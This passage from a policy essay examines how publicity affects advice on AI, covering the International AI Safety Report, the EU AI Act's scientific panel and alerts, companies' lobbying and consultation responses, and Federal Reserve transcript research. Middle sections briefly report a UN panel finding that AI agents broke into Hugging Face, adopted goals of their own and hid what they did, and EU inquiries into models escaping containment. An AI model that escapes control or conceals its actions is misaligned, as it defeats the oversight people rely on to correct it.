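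The reviewers' comments and the writers' replies do not appear to have been published. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat is asked to collate the nominees' comments, but nobody is required to publish them. The IPCC, by contrast, releases its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses once a report is finished. If an AI company asked the writers to tone down a passage about its models and they agreed, readers would have no way to find out. Nothing suggests that this happened, but publishing the companies' comments would show whether it did, and would do little harm, since companies are used to defending their interests in public. Publishing the nominees' comments is riskier, because an official might not criticise a draft frankly if her own government could read what she wrote.

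### Why the writers don't say what to do

The 2024 rules require the report to be "neutral on policy issues". Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the interim version made no policy recommendations, "as requested". This is probably because governments with very different policies had to accept the same document. China and the EU both nominated someone for the 2026 edition, and either might have refused if the writers had been free to endorse the other's laws. Neutrality did not keep the United States involved, however, and it is not among the 29 countries.

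The drawback of the rule against recommending policies is clearest in what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may get stuck with rules that don't work. If they wait for better evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. The writers have spent months on this evidence and presumably have opinions about which mistake would be worse, but ministers don't get to read them. That choice properly belongs to ministers. But the rule also stops the writers from advising against a policy that would be worse than the alternatives in every respect, so they can only lay out the facts and hope that readers notice.

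Some readers find recommendations in the report anyway. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* says the 2026 edition recommends layering several approaches to managing risk. "Several safeguards catch more failures than one" is strictly a finding, but hardly anyone would conclude from it that developers should use only one.

Bengio makes his own recommendations outside the report. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that governments should license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He was evidently willing to recommend licensing in public, so the report's silence on such questions reflects its rules rather than a loss of candor. Because his recommendations are separate from the report, a legislator who opposes licensing can cite it without endorsing its chair's politics. Even so, opponents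 who know his position may suspect that it influenced which findings he emphasised.

### What changes when advisers write for the public

Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts whose work suggests that advice written for publication need not be bland. On 21 September it published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The panel concluded that developers' current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing, and warned in its announcement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Any caution in the safety report may therefore come more from its breadth and many reviewers than from being published. The comparison is rough, though, because the UN panel was writing about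 a single incident and released its brief unedited.

The UN panel also published quickly, about two months after the break-in, when the latest safety report was already seven months old. The report's team had issued two shorter updates in 2025, the second on technical safeguards and risk management, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). The team appears to have issued no update since February 2026.

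More seriously, the report mainly reviews existing research, so it misses results that companies or testing institutes keep private. The 2026 edition notes, for instance, that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If a company had run the same tests and kept the results private, the report would have missed them. Blacked-out passages show readers that something is missing from a document, but a report written for publication has no such marks, even when the most important evidence is secret.

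Because the report is public, it reaches governments that could never run a testing institute of their own. A private memo to British ministers would have been no use to Rwanda or Chile, which both nominated someone to the advisory panel. Nominees are supposed to promote the findings at home, according to the panel's membership list (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*). Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) reported that Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, said he acted as a conduit to the country's AI experts. Publication also lets sceptical readers follow the citations and check the claims. Nobody seems to have measured whether this makes governments trust the report more, but dozens have continued to take part.

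### Who sits on the EU panel

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce those rules since August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) governs the scientific panel that advises the AI Office.

The Commission chooses up to 60 experts after an open call for applications. If qualified candidates apply, it must appoint at least one person from each EU country and from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, but no more than three from any one country. At least four-fifths of the members must come from Europe. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, so the chief executives who sat on the American homeland security board would not qualify. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed.

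Members of the EU scientific panel must declare any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and update the declaration whenever something changes. They also sign a promise not to reveal confidential information they learn through the panel, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it.

The Commission has a good deal of control over the panel. It appoints the chair, on the members' recommendation, and assigns people to each task. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, provide the secretariat. But members can start work on a warning without waiting for the AI Office to ask.

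### What the EU must publish

The secretariat must publish the panel's basic documents "without undue delay":

| Document | Must it be public? | Grounds for withholding | Public by late November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, CVs and declarations of interest | Yes | None | Yes |
| Rules of procedure | Yes | None | Apparently not |
| Opinions and recommendations | Yes | Business secrets or the EU's strategic interests | None apparent |
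| Participants in hearings, and the conclusions | Yes | None | None apparent |
| Warnings about models ("qualified alerts") | Unclear | Unclear | None apparent |
| Minutes, votes and dissents | No | Not applicable | Only short news items about meetings |

Publishing opinions by default is a stronger rule than the one that covers UK AISI's advice to ministers. But the secretariat decides when an exception applies, and the AI Office, which receives the advice, helps run the secretariat. The exception for "strategic interests of the Union" could cover a lot, because the regulation doesn't define the phrase. An official could perhaps use it to withhold an opinion that a European company's model is dangerous, by arguing that Europe needs its own AI industry. The regulation also doesn't require the secretariat to publish the rest of an opinion when only one paragraph is secret.

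### Warnings that may stay private

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office. The panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the AI Act's test for "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties to assess dangers and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities in that test if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

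A majority of all the scientific panel's members, at least 31 on a full panel of 60, must vote for an alert. The panel sends the alert and its reasons to the AI Office through a secure channel, and the Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. If the Office asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has a complete alert. If it decides to act, it can demand documents from the company, test the model or request changes. Otherwise, it closes the alert.

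Most members of the EU panel may have to vote without seeing the best evidence. If a third of the panel agrees, the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a company. Only that member and up to two colleagues may then read them, so at least 57 members would apparently have to rely on their colleagues' account of the documents.

The regulation's list of documents to publish does not mention alerts. It arguably covers them anyway, because the secretariat must publish opinions that the panel gives while carrying out its main tasks, and warning the AI Office is one of those tasks. But elsewhere the regulation mentions alerts separately from those tasks, and most alerts would presumably contain business secrets. I suspect the AI Office will treat them as confidential.

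Keeping an alert secret makes sense at first, because attackers could learn from a public alert which model to try, and a mistaken one could drive away a company's customers before anyone had checked it. These reasons are much weaker once the AI Office has closed the alert or the company has fixed the problem.

The regulation is oddly lax about alerts that officials reject. The AI Office must inform the European AI Board, which represents national governments, before it acts on an alert. If it refuses to ask a company for documents, it must give the panel its reasons and report the decision to the board. But if it closes an alert without acting, it doesn't have to do either, even though outside scrutiny would be most useful then.

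### The first six months

The European Commission appointed all 60 members of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, a page last updated on 5 November, gives their names, biographies and declarations of interest, but no opinions, alerts or rules of procedure. The panel, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control and AI that improves itself.

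After that meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission didn't say which questions came from the panel or whether officials had rejected any. On 23 November the members were still working out the scope of their first projects, so the lack of published opinions probably reflects the panel's newness rather than secrecy.

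Anyone can check the safety report's conclusions, but it gives no advice, so nobody can use it to show that a minister ignored advice. Officials' response to an alert from the scientific panel would clearly show whether they had listened, since they have to act on the alert or close it, but the public might not know that there had been one. The AI Office could fix much of this by announcing each alert once it was safe to do so, with the date, the general type of risk and what officials decided.

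The two bodies may eventually provide some evidence about candor, because several people have worked for both. Bengio, Maksym Andriushchenko, who led a chapter of the 2026 report, and Charlotte Stix, who helped write it, all sit on the EU panel. Once the panel publishes its opinions, researchers could compare what these people write for the panel, where they may recommend action, with what they wrote for the report, where they could not. Researchers still won't be able to see what they put in an alert.

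## Consultation responses from AI companies and safety groups

Governments appoint testing institutes and expert panels to advise them, but companies and campaign groups respond to consultations to further their own aims. They choose which questions to answer and what evidence to leave out, whereas an appointed adviser answers the question a minister asked. An AI company may want lighter rules for itself or stricter ones for its competitors, and a safety group may raise money more easily when people are worried. Their responses may still be right, but readers can judge them better if they know who wrote them.

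Respondents can usually publish their own responses, whatever the government does. For example, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, put its response to a White House consultation on its website (CDT, 2025). A government that keeps responses private therefore mostly hides those that respondents would rather not publish. The worry that publication makes advice less candid is also weaker here than for appointed advisers, because a company trying to win an argument is unlikely to volunteer doubts about its own product, even in private.

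### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House science office asked for ideas for President Trump's AI Action Plan. The Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) required respondents to give a name and state that their document was approved for public release and contained nothing confidential. They also had to let the government reuse the contents "without attribution".

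The White House (2025) released the comments on 24 April, 40 days after the deadline. NITRD, the federal office that ran the consultation, posted 10,068 of them after removing duplicates, irrelevant submissions and sensitive personal information. Outsiders therefore had about three months to study what companies wanted before the plan was due.

For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 responses closely and used a Google language model to sort all the responses. They counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". They discarded the other 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Their "civil society" category includes private individuals, trade associations and the bank JPMorgan, so their comparisons between industry and civil society are rough.

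They found that companies broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation, while advocacy groups and academics put more weight on civil rights, accountability and ways for people to challenge an AI system's decisions. The companies disagreed about a good deal else, often in ways that fit their businesses:

| Respondent | Some of what it asked for | A business reason to want it |
|---|---|---|
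| OpenAI | Federal rules that override state AI laws | One set of rules to follow, not fifty |
| Meta | No export controls on open model weights | It releases open-weight models |
| Anthropic | Required tests for national security risks, and tighter export controls on chips and some model weights | It sells closed models, though the tests would apply to it too |
| Microsoft | More use of American AI by defence and intelligence agencies | It sells cloud services to those agencies |
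| Amazon | New power lines and generation | It runs data centres |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No rules based on "speculative fear" | It invests in start-ups |

Publishing the responses together let readers compare rival claims. Meta argued that restricting open weights would weaken the United States and help China. Anthropic warned that the theft of a single frontier model could undermine the whole export control system. If the companies had met officials separately, an official might have heard only one of these arguments, and neither company could have answered the other.

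The companies also asked openly for what they wanted. OpenAI complained about "layers of laws and bureaucracy" in a response it knew anyone could read. This suggests that publication doesn't stop companies from opposing regulation, but it is weak evidence. The administration had already said it wanted to remove burdensome requirements, so a company risked little by agreeing.

The comments can't show whom the government listened to. According to the AI Now Institute, a coalition of more than 90 groups said in July 2025 that the plan was "written by Big Tech interests", but that was days before the plan came out. Comparing the finished plan with the comments would be a better test of influence, though not a conclusive one. For example, Anthropic asked the government to preserve the US AI Safety Institute, which survived as CAISI, but officials may have intended to keep it anyway.

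### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. The AI Office consulted on it between July and September 2024. The copyright group COMMUNIA published its completed consultation form, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), which includes the consultation's terms. The AI Office said it might publish the responses and told respondents to leave out anything confidential. It also promised a summary based on combined results that would not quote anyone.

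The European Commission says it received more than 430 responses. In December 2025 a researcher, Mateus Carvalho, asked for those on the most serious risks, along with other papers about the drafting. His correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for document requests, shows that the Commission made no offer until 10 February, when it asked him to cut the whole request to 15 documents. The Commission held 427 responses to the original consultation and nearly 1,000 feedback forms on later drafts, and Carvalho replied that 15 would be too few for his research. The Commission later sent him several batches of files, but he was still negotiating 17 months after the consultation closed, whereas anyone could download the American comments after 40 days.

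A summary is much easier to read than 427 responses, but it can leave out who held each view, which is what readers most need to know. A legislator who reads only that many respondents opposed outside testing, for instance, can't tell whether they were independent researchers or the companies that would have to be tested.

Some companies also had better access to the people writing the code. There were more than 1,000 participants, but Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* says a few leading American companies got private meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and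 another campaign group, LobbyControl, concluded that big technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages".

Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and there was a fair reason for extra meetings with the companies that would have to follow the code. Meta's private complaint sounds much like its public response to the White House that spring, in which it warned of an "unworkable regulatory environment" in the American states. In this case, secrecy seems to have hidden the extent of Meta's access more than its views.

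### What OpenAI asked for in private

OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act differed from its public statements. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to find out what the company had told European officials.

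In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper on the EU's proposed AI Act. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not in itself "high risk", a category with strict requirements for transparency and human oversight. It asked the officials to drop an amendment that would have put a model in that category if people could mistake its output for human work. It also sought exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment.

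These positions don't flatly contradict each other. A company can favour licences for the most powerful systems and still think a tool for writing job descriptions needs less supervision. The white paper also came eight months before Altman's testimony, and OpenAI may have changed its mind after releasing ChatGPT in between. The company told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

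People who heard Altman call for regulation in 2023 didn't know that his company had opposed some of the most concrete rules proposed. A general statement in favour of regulation commits a company to very little, while a request to delete a particular clause shows which obligations it wants to avoid. Governments that can publish only part of what companies tell them should therefore publish proposed amendments first.

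The documents don't prove that OpenAI changed the law. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to put the strictest duties on companies that use AI for risky purposes rather than on those that build general models, so officials might have dropped the amendment without OpenAI's paper. Perrigo's story appeared six days after Parliament voted. Legislators could still use it in the final round of negotiations, but it would have been more useful before the vote.

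### Rishi Sunak and private access

Written responses are only one way for a company to influence ministers. While he was prime minister, Rishi Sunak set up the body that became UK AISI, and in 2025 he became a paid adviser to Anthropic. *Business Appointment Application* (2025) contains the advice he received from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which reviewed jobs that former ministers wanted to take.

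The committee found no reason to think the job was a reward for his actions in office. He had met Anthropic once as prime minister, at a discussion with other companies. He told the committee he would give the pay to charity, work only on internal strategy and have no contact with the British government. Even so, the committee saw "a reasonable concern" that people might think the appointment gave Anthropic unfair access and influence, especially while governments were debating how to regulate AI.

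It therefore barred him from lobbying the government for Anthropic, or initiating contact with the government on the company's behalf, until two years after he left office. These restrictions ended in about July 2026, but the ban on using privileged information has no end date. Nothing suggests that he broke the conditions.

A former prime minister can probably get a minister to answer the phone, while a small safety group may have to send its views to a consultation inbox. If the government publishes every written response but says nothing about calls and meetings, readers may conclude that the companies and the safety groups had an equal hearing. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing a short note of each meeting. The European Commission kept a note when OpenAI's staff visited in June 2022, but nobody outside had seen it until Perrigo asked for it. He learned from it that OpenAI's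 staff were worried about the high-risk category.

### Secrets, names and confidential annexes

Respondents sometimes have good reasons to want confidentiality. A company may need to explain an unreleased product. A security researcher may want to describe an unfixed flaw. A small group may fear that if it publicly criticises a company or a government, the company will cut off its access to models or the government will cut off its grant.

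The White House avoided the first two problems by refusing confidential material for the Action Plan. The Federal Register (2025) notice for a later White House consultation, on AI regulation, also excluded it. Excluding confidential material makes publication simple, but officials may miss important evidence, or companies may send it privately instead.

A public response with a confidential annex is usually a better solution. Under an October 2025 notice about a programme to promote American AI exports (Federal Register, 2025), companies could include business secrets if they marked the confidential part, justified keeping it private and cited the legal authority for doing so. FOIA's exemption for commercial information can then protect the annex while the rest stays public.

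The annex should contain facts that could cause harm if published, not the company's opinions. If a company opposes a testing rule because the test would reveal how its safeguards work, it could put the technical explanation in the annex, but it should say publicly that it opposes the rule and roughly why. Officials would also need to reject weak justifications for secrecy, since a company could otherwise put everything embarrassing in the annex.

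An annex doesn't help a group that fears retaliation, because the group's name may be the most sensitive part of the document. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) reports that 81 of 326 respondents to a US consultation on open-weight models stayed anonymous. Some gave a profession, such as "systems engineer", which gave readers some idea of their expertise without identifying them.

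Companies have a weaker claim to anonymity, because readers need to know their interests. The EU's form sensibly allowed individuals to ask for complete anonymity, but allowed organisations to hide only the name of the person who filled it in. A two-person safety group might still need an exception, and officials could describe it as "a small non-profit" after checking that it is one.

### Whether comments change rules

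American agencies must consider public comments before they issue a binding rule. The Action Plan was not a rule, and the White House promised only to take comments "into consideration". Most research on the effect of comments concerns binding rules in other fields, so it may overstate how much comments on AI policy achieve.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how agencies respond to public comments. In one study it covers, Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court. Other researchers, including Susan Webb Yackee, have found that comments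 influence agencies and that businesses have more influence than other commenters.

These findings are compatible. If two-thirds of citations came with no change, about a third came with one, although the agency may have already planned some of those changes. Comments probably change some details but mostly create a record.

That record is still worth publishing, partly because outsiders can check the evidence in it. Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 comments from 40 US government consultations on AI, and had to use FOIA to get 146 that agencies hadn't posted. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited about 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Having fewer citations makes businesses' claims harder to check, despite the industry's frequent calls for evidence-based policy. It doesn't show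 that the claims were wrong, because a company can describe its own experience accurately without citing anything.

Governments rarely explain what they did with the responses. Aaronson and Moreno compared AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia, and found little sign that officials had responded to what people told them. Officials may have used some comments without saying so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers a better model. It summarises more than 60 responses to a public draft and explains how its writers used them in the final version, although it names no respondents.

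## How publishing transcripts changed debate at the Federal Reserve

Outsiders usually can't compare what advisers say in private with what the same people say when they expect publication. They can for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because it later published nearly word-for-word records of meetings that members had thought were private. The same members then went on meeting, knowing that the public would read what they said.

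### The transcripts in the archive

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets American interest rates. Nineteen people join the discussion at its eight meetings a year: the seven governors in Washington, including the chair, and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks. Only 12 of the 19 can vote at any one time.

From the 1970s, Fed staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but they first typed up almost everything and kept a copy (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, 2017).

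The copies became known because Henry Gonzalez, a congressman from Texas, was pressing the Fed to be more open. His bill called for full transcripts. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chair, told a hearing in autumn 1993 that releasing them would make the meetings "nearly unproductive", according to the Texas Observer (1994). Most members found out about the archive during a conference call on 15 October 1993. Within weeks the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts once each was five years old.

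The rule for future meetings came later, in February 1995 according to Hansen and colleagues, or in February 1994 according to *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026). But members could already anticipate it on 12 November 1993, when two Fed officials sent them background papers for a discussion of what to release about "past and future" meetings (Mattingly and Kohn, *Public Release of Information About FOMC Meetings*, 1993). Researchers therefore treat November 1993 as the point when members began to speak with the expectation that their words would be published.

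The Fed's decision to publish transcripts makes a good natural experiment because it surprised most members and had nothing to do with how well their debates were going. The Fed already published minutes, so the change was only a partial move toward openness. The Fed would now also publish every sentence under the speaker's name, after a long delay.

### Why exposure could help or harm

Economists expect publication to have two effects on experts who care what future employers and colleagues think of them. One is discipline, because experts have more reason to study the data before a meeting if outsiders can see how well prepared they are. The other is conformity, because experts who are unsure of their own judgment may keep their doubts to themselves to avoid being the only person to get something wrong.

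Publication may instead lead some experts to dissent too much. Hansen and colleagues cite models in which people who know how good their own judgment is take unexpected positions to look clever.

All these effects should be stronger for newcomers, because outsiders have less to judge them by. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young president with a career to make and a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

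### Two advisers who both say "safe"

Conformity can mislead a minister even when nobody lies. Suppose, for example, that 800 of every 1,000 new AI models are safe and 200 are dangerous. Two advisers each run their own test on a model, and each test is right 70 percent of the time.

The first adviser's test flags the model as dangerous. Tests like hers flag 140 of the 200 dangerous models, but also 240 of the 800 safe ones, so the model is still 63 percent likely to be safe (240 out of 380). If she has to give a one-word verdict and wants to be right, she says "safe". The second adviser's test also flags the model as dangerous, and he reasons the same way.

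If the two tests' errors are independent, both tests will flag 98 dangerous models and 72 safe ones. A model flagged by both is therefore 58 percent likely to be dangerous, but the minister has been told twice that it is safe.

These advisers would be hard to catch by checking their record, because they say "safe" every time and are correct for 80 percent of models. A minister who saw the test results and stopped every model that failed both tests would be correct for 82.6 percent, only slightly more. But she would stop 98 of the 200 dangerous models, while also holding up 72 safe ones. A minister who hears only the verdicts would not stop any of the dangerous models.

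The advisers could avoid the problem by reporting their results or their probabilities. The odds of danger start at 1 to 4. Each "danger" result multiplies them by 7/3, because a dangerous model is 7/3 times as likely as a safe one to fail the test. One failure makes the odds 7 to 12, and two make them 49 to 36. A minister who hears "63 percent safe, down from 80" from both advisers can do this calculation herself.

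Advisers might give the same verdicts in private if the minister remembers who was wrong. But in private they can more easily add "my test failed, though I still think it's probably fine", which an adviser who expects a headline may leave out. The example also depends on the advisers' errors being independent. If both used the same faulty test, the second failure would add no evidence.

### Publishing what advisers said or how it turned out

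In the example, one adviser's evidence was too weak to change the verdict. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that an expert may also hide evidence strong enough to act on. He finds that revealing the consequences of an expert's actions helps, but revealing the actions as well can do harm.

His own illustration is abstract, but it also applies to AI advisers. Suppose half of all models are dangerous and half of all advisers are good. A good adviser always recognises a dangerous model but can only guess about a safe one. A bad adviser always guesses. Outsiders see the adviser's answer and later learn whether the model was dangerous. If she said "danger" and the model was dangerous, they put the chance that she is good at two in three. If she said "safe" and it was dangerous, they know she is bad. If the model was safe, they learn nothing from her answer about whether she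 is good.

So if outsiders take her answers as honest, she can only gain by saying "danger", even when her evidence points to "safe". Outsiders will realise this and stop learning anything from her answers, and whoever relies on her will be right only half the time. If outsiders could see only whether she was right, she would do best to follow her evidence and would be right five times in eight.

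The pressure to conform can therefore produce false alarms as well as false reassurance, depending on which answer makes an adviser look clever. In this example, the pressure doesn't arise and advisers stay honest if the good ones recognise at least three-quarters of safe models. Publishing their advice then does no harm and makes it easier to tell good advisers from bad.

A minister has to hear the advice, so it can be withheld only from the public. In principle, a testing institute could publish how often each adviser had been right without publishing their individual judgments. This would work only for questions that eventually get a clear answer and come up often enough to make a score meaningful.

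Prat also finds that the easier it is to observe results, the safer it is to reveal what experts said, because the fear of being proved wrong keeps them honest. He concludes that an action, or the intention to take it, should stay private until people can see its consequences. He points to Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law but releases the working papers behind a decision only after carrying out the decision.

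### Fewer challenges to the chair

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) was the first study to use the events of 1993 to look for conformity. Votes were a poor measure of it, because FOMC members often argue against a proposal and then vote for it. Iaryczower and colleagues report that between 1970 and 2008, 22 percent of the preferences members voiced differed from the final decision, but only 7 percent of votes were dissents. Meade (2005) notes a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40 percent in the justices' private conference but 9 percent in official decisions.

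Meade had therefore read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower rate, which produced 1,205 stated preferences. Meade and Stasavage compared the meetings before and after the change and found that members voiced less dissent once they expected publication. In an earlier version of the study, Meade and Stasavage (2004) reported less dissent on both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's signal about where rates might go next.

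Iaryczower and colleagues estimate the size of the effect from a longer run of meetings. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chair 29 percent of the time. Afterwards, the rate of disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points for governors and 4 for regional presidents, allowing for economic conditions.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that publication caused all of this. The earlier years included a recession, while growth was steady in the later ones, so members may have had less to argue about. President Clinton also appointed several academic economists as governors in the 1990s, and they may have argued differently from the people they replaced.

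Meade and Stasavage went further in an article for the economics site VoxEU, suggesting that publication gave Greenspan more influence and so led to the looser policy he favoured, according to Naked Capitalism's *Did FOMC Transparency Lead to Overly Low Interest Rates?* (2008). The overall effect on interest rates is unclear, because Iaryczower and colleagues found that after 1993 regional presidents moved towards lower rates while governors moved towards higher ones.

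### More numbers and fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues studied how members spoke as well as whether they disagreed. They followed the 19 people who were members in November 1993 through the four years before that date and the four years after. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used a program that sorts words into topics, such as inflation or trade, by how often the words occur together.

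The study treated the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy, mostly from material they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded. Any effect of publication on discipline should appear mainly in the first part, and any effect on conformity mainly in the second.

To separate the effect of publication from changes in the economy, they compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. A recession affects what everyone talks about, but it shouldn't make newcomers in particular stop asking questions. The last column of the table shows how much the gap between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed shifted, as a percentage of the average before publication began.

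| Measure | Part of the meeting | Change for all members | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | Economy | +53% | +48% |
| Time spent on data | Economy | No clear change | +24% |
| Numbers cited | Interest rates | +45% | +78% |
| Separate statements | Interest rates | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | Interest rates | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Interest rates | No clear change | +3.5% |

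Newcomers seem to have prepared more, and they raised a wider range of topics when describing the economy. But once Greenspan made his proposal, they stuck to fewer topics, asked far fewer questions and made a few long statements instead of joining in a conversation as they once had. Greenspan had warned that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", and he was at least partly right about this part of the meeting.

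The evidence on questions and statements is stronger than the evidence on dissent. The 3.5 percent effect is small, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40. They also used Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent and found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans, though the estimate was in the same direction.

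After 1993 the Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts for readability, which could have removed some short interruptions. These cuts might explain part of the overall fall in statements, but it is hard to see why editors would cut more from newcomers.

The evidence for discipline also has a weakness. As a check, the researchers tested a false date for the change, October 1990, when nothing relevant had occurred. Newcomers' use of numbers in the first part of the meeting appeared to rise by 47.5 percent, almost the same as the 48 percent rise after the real change. The false effect may be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant and the real one was. The other measures showed little sign of an earlier trend. Still, the check is a reason to have less confidence in the 48 percent figure.

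### Whether the advice got better

Hansen and colleagues tried to measure whether the gain from better preparation outweighed the loss from less open debate. They reasoned that if a member says something informative, colleagues will take up the same topics later. They scored each member's influence on this basis, counting influential colleagues more heavily, much as a search engine gives more weight to links from important pages. After the change, newcomers gained influence over the rest of the committee. Their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by between 2 and 12 percent relative to veterans, depending on how similarity was measured. The researchers concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as the loss of open debate, though they did not claim that interest rate decisions improved.

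Influence of this kind is an indirect sign of good advice. A newcomer could also score as influential by guessing what Greenspan would want to talk about next and raising it first. Anyone relying on this measure would then mistake conformity for discipline.

Iaryczower and colleagues studied the question more directly, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. In their model, each member has some private information, a leaning towards higher or lower rates, and a concern for reputation. They used the model to estimate how often members would have given the right recommendation with and without publication.

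In their model, publication makes members more accurate in recessions and less accurate in booms, but raises the chance of a correct recommendation over the whole period. Members conform more on average, but this is outweighed because those with a strong leaning tone it down to look like unbiased experts. For example, a governor who would always prefer lower rates becomes more willing to support a rise when the evidence calls for one.

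This is the most encouraging result for people who favour publication, but it depends on many assumptions. There is no record of which recommendations were correct, so the model infers this from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' own recommendations. If members shared an error, their recommendations could be scored as accurate. The model also treats booms and recessions as the only two possibilities. Even if the model is right, a government that worried much more about inflation than unemployment might prefer secrecy.

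Publication also made regional presidents more sensitive to unemployment in their own districts. They were apparently speaking to people in those districts as well as to economists. Advisers who know their advice will be published may tailor it to whichever audience matters most to their careers, which may not be the public as a whole.

Another possibility is that members still disagreed, but in private. In the week before a meeting, Greenspan used to visit the other governors in their offices to explain which way he was leaning. The regional presidents worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk to him like this. Disagreement fell most among governors, as one would expect if some arguments had moved into those offices, though the transcripts can't show how many did. Private talks can't explain everything, however, because Hansen and colleagues found that their main results got stronger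 when they left the governors out.

### The rule today

The Fed has kept the five-year lag for transcripts and publishes minutes much sooner. The transcripts remain useful partly because they show reasons for disagreement that votes and labels don't. University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) argues that members who seem to differ in how much inflation they will tolerate often differ instead about how many jobs would be lost in bringing inflation down. Members who appear to disagree about recommendations may therefore often disagree about the findings behind them.

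In 2026 attention turned to what Kevin Warsh might change at the Fed. His 2014 review of the Bank of England's practice drew on this research. Hays reports in *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes* that Meade expects him to seek more open debate at the Fed's meetings. The Fed does not appear to have announced any change to the five-year rule so far.

### How far this applies to AI advisers

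FOMC members set interest rates, while AI safety advisers only make recommendations, but this difference was smaller in practice under Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues say the committee worked rather like a group of advisers to a single decision maker, since the other members could hardly ever pass a policy he opposed. A newcomer deciding whether to contradict Greenspan was in much the same position as an AI adviser deciding whether to contradict a minister.

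A bigger difference is that Fed policymakers have more job security than government advisers. A full term for a governor is 14 years, regional presidents serve renewable five-year terms, and the law requires the committee to meet at least four times a year. Greenspan could not stop inviting a member whose remarks looked awkward in a transcript, whereas a minister can stop consulting an adviser or ask someone else. The Fed studies therefore provide a good deal of evidence about candor, but almost none about whether advisers who publish lose access.

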